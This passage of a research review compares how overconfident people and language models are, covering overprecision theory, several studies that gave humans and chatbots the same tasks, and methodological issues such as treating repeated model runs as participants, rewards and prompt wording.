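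In the second of the ten experiments, people predicted how many points a football team would score. Some then divided 100 percent probability among eight ranges of points, some gave a range they were 90 percent sure contained the score, and some did neither. Everyone rated their confidence that their guess was within 5 points of the actual score, estimated the probability of this, and chose between keeping 20 cents and betting it for a chance at 40.

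Hu and Simmons expected to confirm the earlier finding, but in their ten experiments, filling in a distribution usually made people more confident and sometimes made no difference. The result didn't depend on whether people made their best guess before or after doing so. They also tried several ways of reducing confidence, which either had no effect or increased it. Their last two experiments suggest that assigning probabilities reinforces what people already believe.

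Five of the experiments are similar to Moore's October task. Participants answered questions about their own preferences or behavior, predicted how other participants had answered, and judged whether their predictions were within 5 percentage points of the truth. If Moore asked for a distribution before any other measure of certainty, giving the distribution may have raised the certainty participants reported afterward.

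Hu and Simmons also give a reason not to rely on ranges. In the football experiment, answers to their rating and probability questions each correlated at 0.28 with people's willingness to bet. The width of people's ranges correlated at −0.05 when they gave the ranges directly and at −0.11 when the ranges were calculated from distributions. People with narrower ranges were only slightly more willing to bet, if at all.

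### All the ways of being wrong

In *Overprecision is a property of thinking systems*, Moore (2022) proposes that people are too sure of their beliefs because they neglect the ways they could be wrong. There may be too many to consider. A contestant who expects to do well at guessing popular answers may have thought about whether she knows what people take to the beach, but not whether the people surveyed live near one, how the researchers grouped the answers, or whether "bag" would count.

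Little, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *Assumptions, Disagreement, and Overprecision*, turn a similar idea into a mathematical model. People make a simplifying assumption and allow for the uncertainty that remains under it, but not enough for the chance that the assumption is false. The variance that they should report has two parts:

true variance = average variance under each assumption + variance between the assumptions' predictions

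Suppose the people surveyed were equally likely to be all our contestant's age or all her grandparents' age. She would expect to score 8 in the first case and 4 in the second, with a variance of 1 either way. Her best estimate is 6. Each prediction is 2 points from that estimate, so the variance between them is 4, and adding the variance of 1 within each case gives a true variance of 5. If she assumes the respondents were her own age, she estimates 8 and reports a variance of 1, which is too small by 4.

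The model also predicts how much people will disagree. If half of the contestants make each assumption, half will estimate 8 and half 4. The variance of their estimates is then 4, which equals the amount by which each contestant is overprecise. This equality holds when people choose their assumptions independently and in proportion to the chance that each is true.

Little and colleagues tested the idea by showing people a scatterplot and asking them to predict new points. People were more overprecise and disagreed more when it was less certain which assumption was right. Professional economic forecasters were also more overprecise on problems where they disagreed more. The theory therefore helps predict when people will be more overprecise.

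Hu and Simmons's results are harder to reconcile with Moore's theory. If people neglect the ways they could be wrong, a list of every outcome should reduce their overconfidence. One possible explanation is that a slider labeled "3" reminds a student that she could have scored 3, but gives her no reason why she might have. Earlier studies that Hu and Simmons cite did reduce overconfidence by asking people to consider alternatives or what they didn't know.

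In May 2022, about six months before ChatGPT's release, Moore said that his theory also explains why overprecision is ubiquitous among artificially intelligent agents. His explanation is plausible for language models, which can settle on one reading of a question and base everything else on it. But the evidence on item confidence is more mixed than "ubiquitous" suggests, since strong models were underconfident on the unknowable questions in *ConfidenceBench*.

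Agreement between models is also weaker evidence than agreement between people who think independently, because models tend to share mistakes. They could agree closely and still be badly overprecise.

### Being wrong without being irrational

Dorst (2023) argues in *Being Rational and Being Wrong* that poor calibration isn't necessarily a failure of reasoning, though researchers often treat it as one. In his example, about 200 people guessed which of two American cities had more inhabitants. They were 75 percent confident on average but right only 45 percent of the time. Their confidence didn't match their accuracy, but their evidence may still have justified it.

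Dorst describes a student whose teacher gave her an outdated geography textbook. She gets a lot wrong because she was misinformed, not because she was careless. He also imagines a coin with a 60 percent chance of landing heads. Someone who knows this should be 60 percent confident in heads on every toss, even if only 30 of 100 tosses land heads.

Bad luck of that kind can't explain much in practice. The chance of getting 30 or fewer heads from such a coin is roughly one in a billion, and a study with many unrelated questions is similarly protected against bad luck.

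Another of Dorst's examples, which is harder to dismiss, is an urn containing 60 coins with two heads and 40 with two tails. Someone draws one coin and tosses it ten times. Beforehand, you should be 60 percent confident in heads on each toss, yet either all ten will be heads or none will. More tosses won't bring the share of heads closer to 60 percent, because they all depend on a single draw. Repeated runs of one language model are much like tosses of the same coin.

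Over many urns, however, 60 percent would prove right, and the tosses would make you look underconfident more often than overconfident. If overprecision were only this kind of accident, studies should often find underprecision too. Moore and Healy report that changing how researchers ask the question changes the amount of overprecision but does not reverse it. Li and colleagues' results on other people's scores are an exception, but the usual pattern is too one-sided to be due to chance.

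Dorst's objection is stronger for outdated textbooks, because they could produce a one-sided pattern. The objection is weaker when people get feedback, because a student who keeps finding that her confident answers are wrong has a reason to doubt her textbook. Moore and Healy's students learned the results after every quiz and were still overprecise in every round.

Dorst proposes predicting how far a reasonable person's confidence would depart from her accuracy, and then comparing real people with that prediction. Moore's MAD rule doesn't make this comparison. A respondent whose distribution is too narrow has understated how uncertain the matter was, but she may have had no way of knowing better. Someone deciding whether to rely on a model's stated certainty needs to know only whether it is misleading. Dorst agrees that calibration is a good guide to how wrong past judgments were and how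 to improve.

### Distributions stated by language models

When a model estimates that 38 percent of people would say "towel" and 27 percent "sunscreen", the distribution describes people's answers, not the model's uncertainty about its estimates. The model could be sure of those percentages or have no idea whether they are right. To measure overprecision, a researcher has to ask the model how likely it thinks other percentages are. Michael and colleagues came close to this with LifeEval, which fixed the width of a range and asked models how likely it was to contain the truth.

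Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, asked models for something more like a belief distribution than a single number. A model gave five estimates and assigned each a weight for how likely it was, and the weights had to add up to 1.

In one example, GPT-6.1 Sol read about Tomasz, a keen hiker who keeps a record of the birds he sees. It then judged how likely it was that he drives a long-haul truck and belongs to a birdwatching club. Asked for one number, it answered 2 percent. Asked for five, it gave these:

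| Estimate | Weight |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.15 |
| 1% | 0.30 |
| 2% | 0.30 |
| 3% | 0.15 |
| 5% | 0.10 |

The weighted mean is 1.925 percent, and the MAD is about 0.98 percentage points. But Tomasz is fictional, so there is no true distribution to compare it with.

Jhang mainly wanted to know whether several estimates are more accurate than one, and often they weren't. In one experiment, asking models to add weights to their estimates increased the average error by 2.75 percentage points on problems where Bayes's rule gives the right probability. On problems that tested the effect of wording, it increased the error by 2.05 points and widened the gap between differently worded versions by 3.88 points. The errors grew because the request for weights changed the estimates themselves. When Jhang averaged the same estimates with and without the weights, the results differed by less than 0.1 points.

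Hu and Simmons's participants became more confident after filling in a distribution, and Jhang's models became less accurate when asked for weights. Either effect could distort a comparison between people and models. A researcher could check for both by asking some respondents for a distribution and others for a single estimate.

A researcher can also ask a model the same question again without its earlier answer affecting the new one, which is difficult with people. Suppose a model estimates its quiz score three times. Each time it puts 80 percent on one score and 10 percent on each neighboring score, but the most likely score is 5 on the first run, 7 on the second and 9 on the third. Each distribution has a MAD of 0.2, but the average of the three distributions has a MAD of 1.4. If the true MAD is 1.2, the model looks overprecise when the researcher calculates the MAD for each run separately,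 and slightly underprecise when the researcher averages the distributions first.

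## Experiments that gave people and models the same questions

Most of the experiments on models described so far had no human participants. The few that gave people and models the same questions produced conflicting results about which group is more overconfident. They also leave much of Moore's question open, because none measured overplacement or separated overprecision from overestimation.

### Five tasks for people and chatbots

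*Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) came closest to what Moore describes. In each of its five experiments, people and chatbots did a task and then estimated how many of their answers were right, so the results measure overestimation separately from overprecision.

| Task | People | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the winners of American football games | 502 | ChatGPT-3.5 and Bard, once a week for 9 or 10 weeks |
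| Predict the winners of nine Oscars | 106 | ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 15 runs each |
| Name what 20 sketches show, as in Pictionary | 164 | ChatGPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Flash, 30 runs each |
| Answer 22 trivia questions | 110 | Claude Haiku 3.5, Claude Sonnet 3.5, ChatGPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, 100 runs each |
| Answer 30 questions about an unnamed university | 110 | Claude Haiku 3.5, Claude Sonnet 3.7, ChatGPT-4o and Gemini Flash 2.0, 100 runs each |

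(Bard is the former name of Gemini.) The researchers used the chatbots' ordinary websites and the best versions that were free at the time.

The answers to the trivia questions took some work to look up. One was whether more or fewer than 75 baseball players hit exactly one home run in the 2024 season (69 did). Nobody could look up the answers to the questions about the university, such as whether the women's basketball team had better grades than the men's.

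Neither people nor chatbots were clearly more overconfident when predicting events. People expected to get 58.7 percent of the football games right and got 60.6 percent. ChatGPT's estimate was within a point of its score, while Bard expected 65.7 percent and got 56.7. On the Oscars, people and ChatGPT both overestimated their scores by about 0.6 out of 9, and Gemini's estimates were exactly right on average. These figures are rough because no chatbot did either task more than 15 times.

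### Before and after the task

In the other three experiments, people and models estimated their total scores twice, first after a short practice round that revealed the correct answers and again after the main round, which did not reveal them. The table shows average overestimation before and after the main round, with negative numbers for underestimation.

| | Sketches (of 20) | Trivia (of 22) | University (of 30) |
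|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.7 → 0.5 | −0.4 → −1.8 | 2.5 → 1.3 |
| ChatGPT | 0.7 → 3.6 | 3.3 → 3.4 | 6.4 → 6.6 |
| Gemini | 9.1 → 13.5 | 4.9 → 6.7 | 1.1 → 3.6 |
| Claude Sonnet | not tested | −2.1 → −1.1 | −0.3 → 1.0 |
| Claude Haiku | not tested | 1.6 → 0.5 | 3.9 → 3.4 |

Gemini's result on the 20 sketches was the most extreme. It predicted that it would name 10, named about 1, and then estimated that it had named 14.

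Cash and colleagues conclude that people learn about their own performance by doing a task, while models largely fail to. The researchers suggest that people notice whether an answer came easily, and that models have no such feeling. In an interview with the Psychonomic Society, Oppenheimer says that people's estimates become "much better calibrated" after the task.

The published figures support the weaker claim that people lowered their estimates after all three tasks. This made the estimates more accurate only when they had started too high. On the trivia questions, the average estimate fell to 9.7 out of 22, although random guessing would get 11 right on average.

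Calibration error, the average absolute difference between each respondent's estimate and score, is a better test of whether individuals learned. On the sketches, people's calibration error fell from 2.95 to 2.36. Their average estimate fell by only 0.23, so a general drop in confidence can't explain the whole improvement, and some people must have noticed how well they were doing. On the university questions, the error fell from 4.84 to 4.28, which could be due to chance. On the trivia questions, the error didn't fall.

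The models did revise their estimates. ChatGPT and Gemini raised theirs every time, though ChatGPT's increases were sometimes slight. Sonnet also raised its estimates both times, which made them more accurate on the trivia questions, where it had underestimated itself, but not on the university questions. Only Haiku lowered its estimates, and its calibration error was smaller after both tasks.

The increases may occur because the conversation is full of the chatbot's own answers by the end of the task. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models are more confident in an answer when it appears to be their own.

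Newer models don't all follow the pattern either. In *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026), eight models acted as embodied agents, which carry out tasks through a real or simulated body. All eight judged their final results more accurately after the task than before it. They first expected near-complete success and gradually lowered their forecasts, but most still overestimated how much they had completed.

The results for programming agents in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* were closer to the older pattern. Estimates made before starting a task tended to distinguish successes from failures better than estimates from an ordinary review afterward, although the difference was not always statistically reliable. Neither study had human participants, and no replication of Cash and colleagues' tasks with current models has turned up, so their finding about learning may not hold for models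 in general.

### More overconfident but no less accurate

Cash and colleagues made 24 comparisons between the calibration errors of models and people, counting estimates before and after a task separately. The models did better in 13 comparisons, equally well in 4 and worse in 7. The two Claude models account for 8 of the 13 wins and none of the losses.

This might suggest that people were the more overconfident group, but the table above shows otherwise. After the task, the models' average overestimation was higher than people's in nine of the ten comparisons. (In one of these, Sonnet simply underestimated itself by less.)

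The trivia questions show how both results can be true. ChatGPT overestimated its score by 3.4 points on average, and people underestimated theirs by 1.8. But the calibration errors were almost the same, 3.4 for ChatGPT and 3.7 for people, because some people guessed far too high and others far too low. The question in Moore's October abstract is who is more overconfident, so the relevant figure is the average, which shows whether estimates were too high or too low. Someone deciding whose estimate to trust would care more about the size of the error, whatever its direction.

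### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Even a respondent who estimates her total score perfectly may not know which of her answers are right. Cash and colleagues therefore also recorded confidence in each answer and calculated the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

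| | Football | Oscars | Sketches | Trivia | University |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| ChatGPT | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Bard/Gemini | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Claude Sonnet | not tested | not tested | not tested | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| Claude Haiku | not tested | not tested | not tested | 0.48 | 0.54 |

Gemini scored 0.74 on the sketches because it tended to be more confident in its few correct answers than in its wrong ones, though this figure rests on only about 28 correct answers out of 600. It was still far too confident in everything, and its estimated total was far too high. On the university questions, Sonnet's estimated total was within about a point of its score, but its confidence in each answer was almost useless for telling which ones were correct.

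The table makes people look slightly worse than they were because it pools everyone's answers, comparing a timid person's right answers with a bold person's wrong ones. When Cash and colleagues calculated the measure for each person and then averaged the results, people's football score rose from 0.52 to 0.62, the same as Bard's. Pooling matters less for models because a model uses the confidence scale in much the same way from run to run.

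Recent studies of models alone disagree about how well models' confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. According to *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), stated confidence in five of six leading models was either unrelated to correctness or tended to be higher for wrong answers. The models differed consistently in their average confidence, so a stated percentage mostly indicated which model had given it. But in *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), GPT-5 had an AUROC of 0.92. It answered 94 percent of the 135 trials correctly, so the AUROC depends on fewer than ten wrong answers.

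### Where people and models diverge

In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) found a much clearer difference between people and models. They used an algorithm to generate yes-or-no reasoning problems that the models were unlikely to have seen in training. Five models and a large online sample of people answered the problems and stated how likely each answer was to be right.

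People were right 66 percent of the time and were 70 percent confident on average. The models' confidence exceeded their accuracy by 20 percentage points (OpenAI's o1) to 60 (GPT-3.5). GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 were about as accurate as people, and o1 was slightly more accurate, so differences in ability don't fully explain why the models were more overconfident. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are based on confidence in individual answers, so they mix overestimation with overprecision.

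When people were completely sure of an answer, they were right 81 percent of the time, and GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 did about as well. But for every 10-point drop in confidence, accuracy fell by about 5 points for people and about 25 points for GPT-4o and o1.

Suppose a person and a model are both right 81 percent of the time when certain. These slopes imply that at 90 percent confidence, the person is right about 76 percent of the time and the model only 56 percent. At 50 percent confidence, people were actually right 54 percent of the time, so they slightly underrated themselves.

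Sun and colleagues think that a model can't detect what is missing from its training data. A person who recognizes the name of a Roman emperor may also realize that she knows little about Rome.

But a steep slope also means that the models' confidence was informative. Answers they gave with 90 percent confidence were much more likely to be wrong than those they gave with 100 percent. The models used only a narrow part of the scale. A reader who knew this could correct for it, but one who took "90 percent" literally would be badly misled. People used more of the scale, and in nearly 35 percent of their answers they put their chance of being right at 50:50.

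### Buzzing in against trivia teams

People can show how confident they are by when they choose to answer, without stating a percentage. *GRACE* (Sung, Fleisig and colleagues, 2025) used a quiz in which a moderator reads out clues that gradually get easier, and a team can interrupt at any point to answer. A team that buzzes too early risks a wrong answer, but if it waits too long, the other team may answer first.

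The researchers hired experienced writers and editors to produce 243 questions, then had 17 teams of experienced players compete live against GPT-4, GPT-4o and the much smaller Mistral 7B. On one question about Vincent van Gogh's self-portraits, GPT-4o buzzed early with "Rodin statues" and lost 5 points, while the human team waited and earned 10.

Sung and colleagues also had 15 players guess after every clue and say whether they would buzz. On most questions, these players were more than 50 percent likely to buzz when their guess was right. The models were less than 45 percent likely to do so, and they typically buzzed on wrong guesses more often than people did. The models were therefore too confident when wrong and not confident enough when right. Distinguishing poorly between right and wrong answers doesn't necessarily lead a model to overestimate how many it got right.

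To make the quiz hard for models, the researchers told the question writers to make GPT-3.5 guess wrong until near the end of each question, and encouraged clues that made it confidently wrong. Gigerenzer's complaint about unusual questions applies here, because questions chosen to fool one model will probably make similar models look overconfident. The researchers also set a confidence threshold for each model, based on how people had played on ordinary questions, instead of letting the models decide when to buzz.

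Sung and colleagues score a model on each question by multiplying its confidence by +1 for a right guess or −1 for a wrong one, then by the share of human teams that haven't yet answered correctly. In a hypothetical case, a model is 80 percent confident in a wrong guess. It scores −0.8 × 0.9, or −0.72, if 10 percent of teams have already answered correctly, and −0.08 if 90 percent have. The idea is that a confident mistake does more harm when people don't know the answer either.

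This score measures more than calibration. A model that is always 50 percent confident and right half the time is perfectly calibrated, but the points it gains and loses cancel out. To get the maximum score, a model would have to know every answer before the human teams did.

Sung and colleagues found that people were generally better calibrated than the models, but they warn that skill varied greatly even among experienced players. The best teams easily beat the best models, but some other teams didn't.

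### One person against fifteen models

*ConfidenceBench*, the most recent direct comparison, tested 15 models and one human volunteer on 200 multiple-choice questions. The volunteer had internet access and one minute per question.

The main measure was the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. Someone who is 80 percent sure gets 0.04 if she is right and 0.64 if she is wrong. Guessing at random with 25 percent confidence gives 0.1875 on average.

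The volunteer scored 0.105, nearly level with the best models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which both scored 0.103. Five of the models did worse than random guessing, and the volunteer did far better than the worst models. However, one volunteer can't represent people in general.

Respondents can also get better Brier scores by knowing more answers, and the scores don't show whether a respondent was overconfident or underconfident. Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question in the test. FutureSearch's *Some rare examples of AIs being underconfident* reports similar underconfidence in forecasts by Opus 4.6 and other models. So not all recent models show the large overconfidence that Sun and colleagues found in older ones.

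### Why the verdicts differ

In Cash and colleagues' sketching task, the difference in overconfidence between ChatGPT and people depended on when they were asked to estimate their scores. Before the task, both overestimated by the same amount, 0.7 out of 20. Afterward, ChatGPT overestimated its score by about seven times as much as people did.

Whether people or models appear more overconfident also depends on which model is tested. After answering the university questions, people overestimated their scores by 1.3 points, ChatGPT by 6.6 and Sonnet by 1.0.

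The same person can also appear more or less confident depending on how researchers ask. On the trivia questions, the confidence scale for each answer started at 50 percent, so every participant's ratings implied a total of at least 11 correct out of 22. When participants estimated their total directly, they averaged 9.7. The direct estimates made them look underconfident, but the ratings for each answer could not have shown nearly as much underconfidence because of the 50 percent minimum. For models, the review *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that verbal confidence, numerical ratings and probabilities taken from inside the model do not measure the same thing.

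Difficulty is harder to compare because people and models don't always struggle with the same questions. On the sketches, ChatGPT and people tended to be overconfident about the same items, with a correlation of 0.91. On the trivia questions, people's overconfidence was almost unrelated to any model's. When a quiz is harder for one group, the hard-easy effect will tend to make that group look more overconfident. Xu and colleagues also found that their models were less sensitive to difficulty than people typically are, so the group that is more overconfident on a hard quiz may not be on an easy one.

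Family Feud questions could be easy or hard for both models and people. For example, both might find it easy to guess what people take to the beach, but not what people complain about at work.

### When people use a model's answers

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers and colleagues compared readers' confidence in three models' answers with the models' own confidence, calculated from their internal probabilities. Readers tended to trust the answers more than those probabilities justified.

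When the researchers chose explanations whose wording matched the model's confidence, readers got better at judging its accuracy and at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. The experiments involved 301 people, according to UC Irvine (2025), where Steyvers works. Readers in these experiments overrated the model, which is different from overestimating their own performance.

Sun and colleagues tested how a model's answers affect people's confidence in themselves. After answering a question, some participants saw the answer of GPT-4o, o1 or Llama 3.1 and could revise their own. Their accuracy rose by roughly 6 or 7 percentage points, but their confidence rose more. The gap between confidence and accuracy, initially about 4 points, grew by 4.2 points for people who saw only the model's answer and by 7.6 points for those who also saw the model's stated confidence.

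The effect came from people who had been unsure of their answers. In this group, seeing both the answer and the model's confidence raised accuracy by 11.9 points and widened the gap by 14.1. People who were already confident hardly changed. When the model was only 80 to 90 percent confident, its answers still made people more overconfident but didn't make them more accurate.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), people with access to models were more confident and better calibrated than people without it, though both groups were very overconfident. When they said they were 100 percent sure, people with access averaged about 45 percent accuracy, compared with 35 percent for those without.

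Familiarity with AI doesn't seem to protect people from overconfidence. In a study described in Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, people who used ChatGPT overestimated how well they had done, and those who considered themselves more AI-literate overestimated by more. According to PsyPost's *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence*, strong and weak performers overestimated their scores by similar amounts.

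*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of a cartoon turtle. They could always decline to answer. Some could consult a model that the researchers had chosen because it nearly always got these questions wrong.

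In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36 percent of the time without the model and only 6 percent of the time with it. In a repeat with prewritten wrong answers, they declined 44 percent of the time without the model and 3 percent with it. In the last experiment, people saw the advice automatically, and the results were similar.

The second experiment also measured confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100:

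| | Declined to answer | Answered correctly | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model, no money at stake | 17% | 28% | 29.6 |
| Model, no money at stake | 1% | 10% | 75.9 |
| No model, money at stake | 21% | 33% | 37.7 |
| Model, money at stake | 2% | 17% | 73.5 |

People's confidence was close to their accuracy when they answered without the model, but exceeded it by more than 60 points when they answered with the model and no money was at stake. This comparison of confidence with accuracy is rough, because the study asked "How confident are you about your answer?" and didn't ask for a probability.

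People gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. These stakes led them to consult the model less and made them more accurate, but barely affected their confidence when the model was available. In the two later experiments, which reminded people of the stakes before every question, those playing for money declined to answer 7 or 8 percent of the time with access to the model and about 40 percent of the time without it.

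These participants resemble Dorst's student with the outdated textbook. Someone who has usually had good answers from chatbots has some reason to trust the next answer, and Marcoccia and colleagues didn't test whether people would behave the same way with a model that was usually right. But without money at stake, people with access to the model attempted more questions and got fewer right, so it must have led some of them to give wrong answers to questions they could have answered correctly without it.

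## What it means for one group to be more overconfident

Searches up to 5 December 2026 found no results from the study that Moore listed on the Social Science Prediction Platform in October. When results appear, readers may summarize them as "models are more overconfident than people". That summary depends on five assumptions, any of which could be false: that the three measures agree, that the groups differ in judgment and not only in skill, that the respondents represent their groups, that both groups faced the same conditions, and that the difference would reappear on another task.

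### The measures can disagree

Suppose models overestimate their scores by 1.5 points and people by 0.5, while people overplace themselves by 1 point and models don't overplace themselves at all. (Figures in this section are invented unless they come from a named study.) Neither group is more overconfident overall. A researcher could average the measures, but she would first have to decide how much overplacement is as bad as a point of overestimation.

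Researchers often put different measures on a common scale by dividing each by its standard deviation, which reflects how much respondents vary. This can mislead when one group consists of repeated runs of a model. For example, if a model overestimates by 0.5 points with a standard deviation of 0.25, and people overestimate by 1 point with a standard deviation of 2, the model's error is 2 standard deviations and the people's is 0.5. The model looks four times as overconfident as people, although its error in points is half as large.

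Moore and Healy report that one kind of overconfidence, overprecision, also reduces another, overestimation. In their quiz model, a student who expected a 5 and scored a 2 should estimate her score at 2.75 on average, because her sense of how the quiz went is noisy. If she is too sure of that sense, and takes its noise variance to be 0.5 when it is 2, she will rely on it more and estimate about 2.2, which is closer to her actual score.

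A group can be "more overconfident" than another without being overconfident. If people underestimate their scores by an average of 2 points and models by an average of 0.5, the models rank higher on the overestimation scale, but their average estimate is closer to their average score. A report of the result should therefore give each group's figure as well as the difference.

### When one group is better at the task

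Suppose people and models estimate their scores by the same rule. They give a quarter of the weight to a prior expectation of 5 and the rest to evidence from doing the task, which is right on average. A group with an average score of 8 will estimate 7.25 on average, and a group with an average score of 3 will estimate 3.5. Only the weaker group overestimates, even though both groups use the same rule.

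Giving both groups the same questions doesn't solve this, because the two groups may find different questions hard. Difficulty has to be defined by how well each group does on the questions.

A researcher could compare people and models with the same score. Under the shared rule, people and models that scored 5 would both estimate 5 on average, and the false difference would disappear.

But comparing members with the same score can create a false difference when their groups start with different expectations. Suppose the strong group correctly expects an average of 8, the weak group correctly expects 3, and each member's estimate is 0.25 times the group's expectation plus 0.75 times their own score. Among those who scored 5, members of the strong group estimate 0.25 × 8 + 0.75 × 5, or 5.75, and members of the weak group estimate 4.5. The gap is 1.25 points, even though each group's average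 estimate is exactly right.

Researchers can tell these cases apart by asking for estimates before the task as well as after it, to learn what each group expected. They can also vary the difficulty so that both groups do well on some questions and badly on others. If the two groups had similar expectations beforehand, and models still overestimate more than people at every level of performance, a difference in skill no longer explains the result.

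### Five hundred people and five hundred runs

Five hundred runs of one model are repeated samples from a single system, whereas 500 people each have their own memories and habits. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, describe a method that relies on this, in which researchers ask a model the same question many times and treat the consistency of its answers as a sign of its confidence. Someone who counts the runs as separate participants mistakes one system's uncertainty for disagreement among individuals.

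This can make error bars far too small. Suppose a study has 500 people whose overestimation has a standard deviation of 2 points. The standard error of their average, which measures how much that average would typically vary from one sample of people to the next, is 2/√500, or about 0.09 points.

The same study runs ten models 50 times each. The models differ from one another with a standard deviation of 2 points, and runs of the same model differ with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the ten models are a random sample of all models, then

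variance of the models' average = *B*/*m* + *W*/(*m* × *r*)

where *B* is the variance between models, *W* is the variance between runs, *m* is the number of models and *r* is the number of runs of each. This gives 4/10 + 0.25/500, or about 0.4, so the standard error is 0.63. A researcher who treated all 500 runs as independent would get 0.09, the same as for people. In fact, the runs contain about as much information about models in general as 11 independent respondents would.

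If models overestimated by 1 point more than people, the difference would be nearly eight times its standard error under the wrong calculation, which would look like overwhelming evidence, but only about 1.6 times under the right one, which could easily be chance. Running each model a thousand times would hardly help, because almost all of the uncertainty comes from having only ten models.

The small error bar is acceptable for the narrower claim that a particular version of Claude overestimated its score on a particular set of questions. Fifty runs may be enough to show that, but they can't show what another company's model would do.

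Even ten models are rarely a random sample, because researchers choose them and several may come from the same company. Barkan and colleagues had models from the Claude, GPT and Llama families predict their success on 1,140 short Python programming tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate. The overestimation tended to be smaller in newer Claude models but showed no trend in the other two families. An average across models would therefore depend on which families and generations the researchers included.

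A single chatbot name can also refer to several systems. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, Cash and colleagues collected their data over two years, while companies kept updating the chatbots. The university considers this a strength because overconfidence appeared in different versions. But two runs labeled "ChatGPT" may therefore differ more than two runs on the same day would.

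The questions are a sample too. If a study asks only ten questions and one has a surprising answer, every run of a model and most people may miss it. Adding respondents to either group won't make the ten questions more typical.

### What pooling does to the spread

Counting runs as respondents also affects overprecision if the researcher compares each group's beliefs with the spread of that group's scores. Suppose people and a model both report distributions with a MAD of 1 for the score of another member of their group. The actual scores have a MAD of 1.5 across people but only 0.3 across runs of the model. People then look overprecise and the model looks underprecise, although both reported equally wide distributions.

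Pooling different models can reverse the result. If nine models always score 8, their scores have a MAD of zero. Adding one weak model that always scores 3 raises the MAD to 0.9. A model with a reported MAD of 0.5 is therefore underprecise by the first benchmark but overprecise by the second.

Part of the variation between runs comes from temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. At a temperature of zero, 500 runs may be nearly identical, and the standard error shrinks to almost nothing even though the researcher has learned nothing more. Researchers can't always choose this setting. For example, Michael and colleagues could run GPT-o3 only at 1.0.

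### Rewards

Money can change how people answer, as it did in the film experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, but it doesn't necessarily eliminate overconfidence. *CogBias* (2026) cites a 1996 study by Brenner and co-authors in which people remained overconfident even when paid for accuracy.

A prize that people misunderstand can hide overprecision. In one of the experiments in *Overconfidence over the lifespan*, Julia Prims and Moore asked for ranges that should contain the truth 90 percent of the time, and offered cash prizes for good performance. They planned to use a scoring rule that rewards honest answers, but many participants gave absurdly wide ranges, apparently because they thought a range only had to contain the right answer. In the next experiment, Prims and Moore offered no prize for the ranges, and only 20 percent of the ranges contained the truth.

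An equivalent reward for a model is harder to identify. A model cannot spend money, and a promise of $10 is only more text in its prompt. However, its training may have rewarded confident answers before the experiment began.

Rewards also affect what a stated confidence means. Suppose a respondent loses ten points for any wrong answer she gave with more than 90 percent confidence, and nothing for other mistakes. She might sensibly say 85 percent when she believes 95. A researcher would find her underconfident, even though she had misjudged nothing. Steyvers and Peters point out that people's apparent over- or underconfidence can be the best response to the rewards they face. The same could apply to a model's training.

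A researcher could explain the scoring rule to half of the people and half of the model runs. If the explanation changed only people's answers, part of the difference between the groups would come from the reward and not from how well each group judges itself.

### The wording of the prompt

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked models for their confidence in each of the four options to a question. Since only one option is right, the four figures should add up to 100 percent. The totals ranged from about 198 to 315 percent when the researchers presented each option as the model's own answer, and from about 135 to 243 percent when they presented it as the user's. Both sets of totals exceed 100 percent, so neither set of figures can be the model's "true" confidence.

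Xu and colleagues found that asking models for their confidence separately from their answers reduced calibration errors on hard tasks, where overconfidence was greatest. When they told models to answer as people of different races, genders and ages, the models' confidence changed in stereotyped ways. Researchers sometimes give each run a different character to get more varied "participants". In a study of overconfidence, that could add the model's stereotypes about who is confident, and the runs would still all come from the same model.

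Settings outside the prompt also affect overconfidence. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) cites earlier work in which models became more overconfident when researchers let them reason for longer, because their accuracy fell sharply while their confidence stayed high. But in Michael and colleagues' LifeEval test, the reasoning models were better calibrated than the chat models, so more reasoning doesn't have a consistent effect.

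The wording of instructions can affect both people's and models' confidence. Giving both groups identical instructions is a reasonable start, but the same sentence may raise a model's confidence and leave a person's unchanged. A difference between the groups that holds up under several reasonable wordings is therefore much better evidence than a large difference under a single wording.

### Stated confidence and internal probabilities

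People can only state their confidence or show it through behavior such as betting. With some models, a researcher can also look at the probability the model assigns to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) as it writes. If the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9 as the answer to a question, the researcher can treat that as 90 percent confidence.

These internal figures, like the confidence a model states, depend on the prompt. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) collected five small open models' answers to questions from four datasets. They then measured the probability each model assigned to its own answer after different introductory text. For answers of several tokens, they took the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so 0.9 and 0.4 would give √(0.9 × 0.4), or 0.6.

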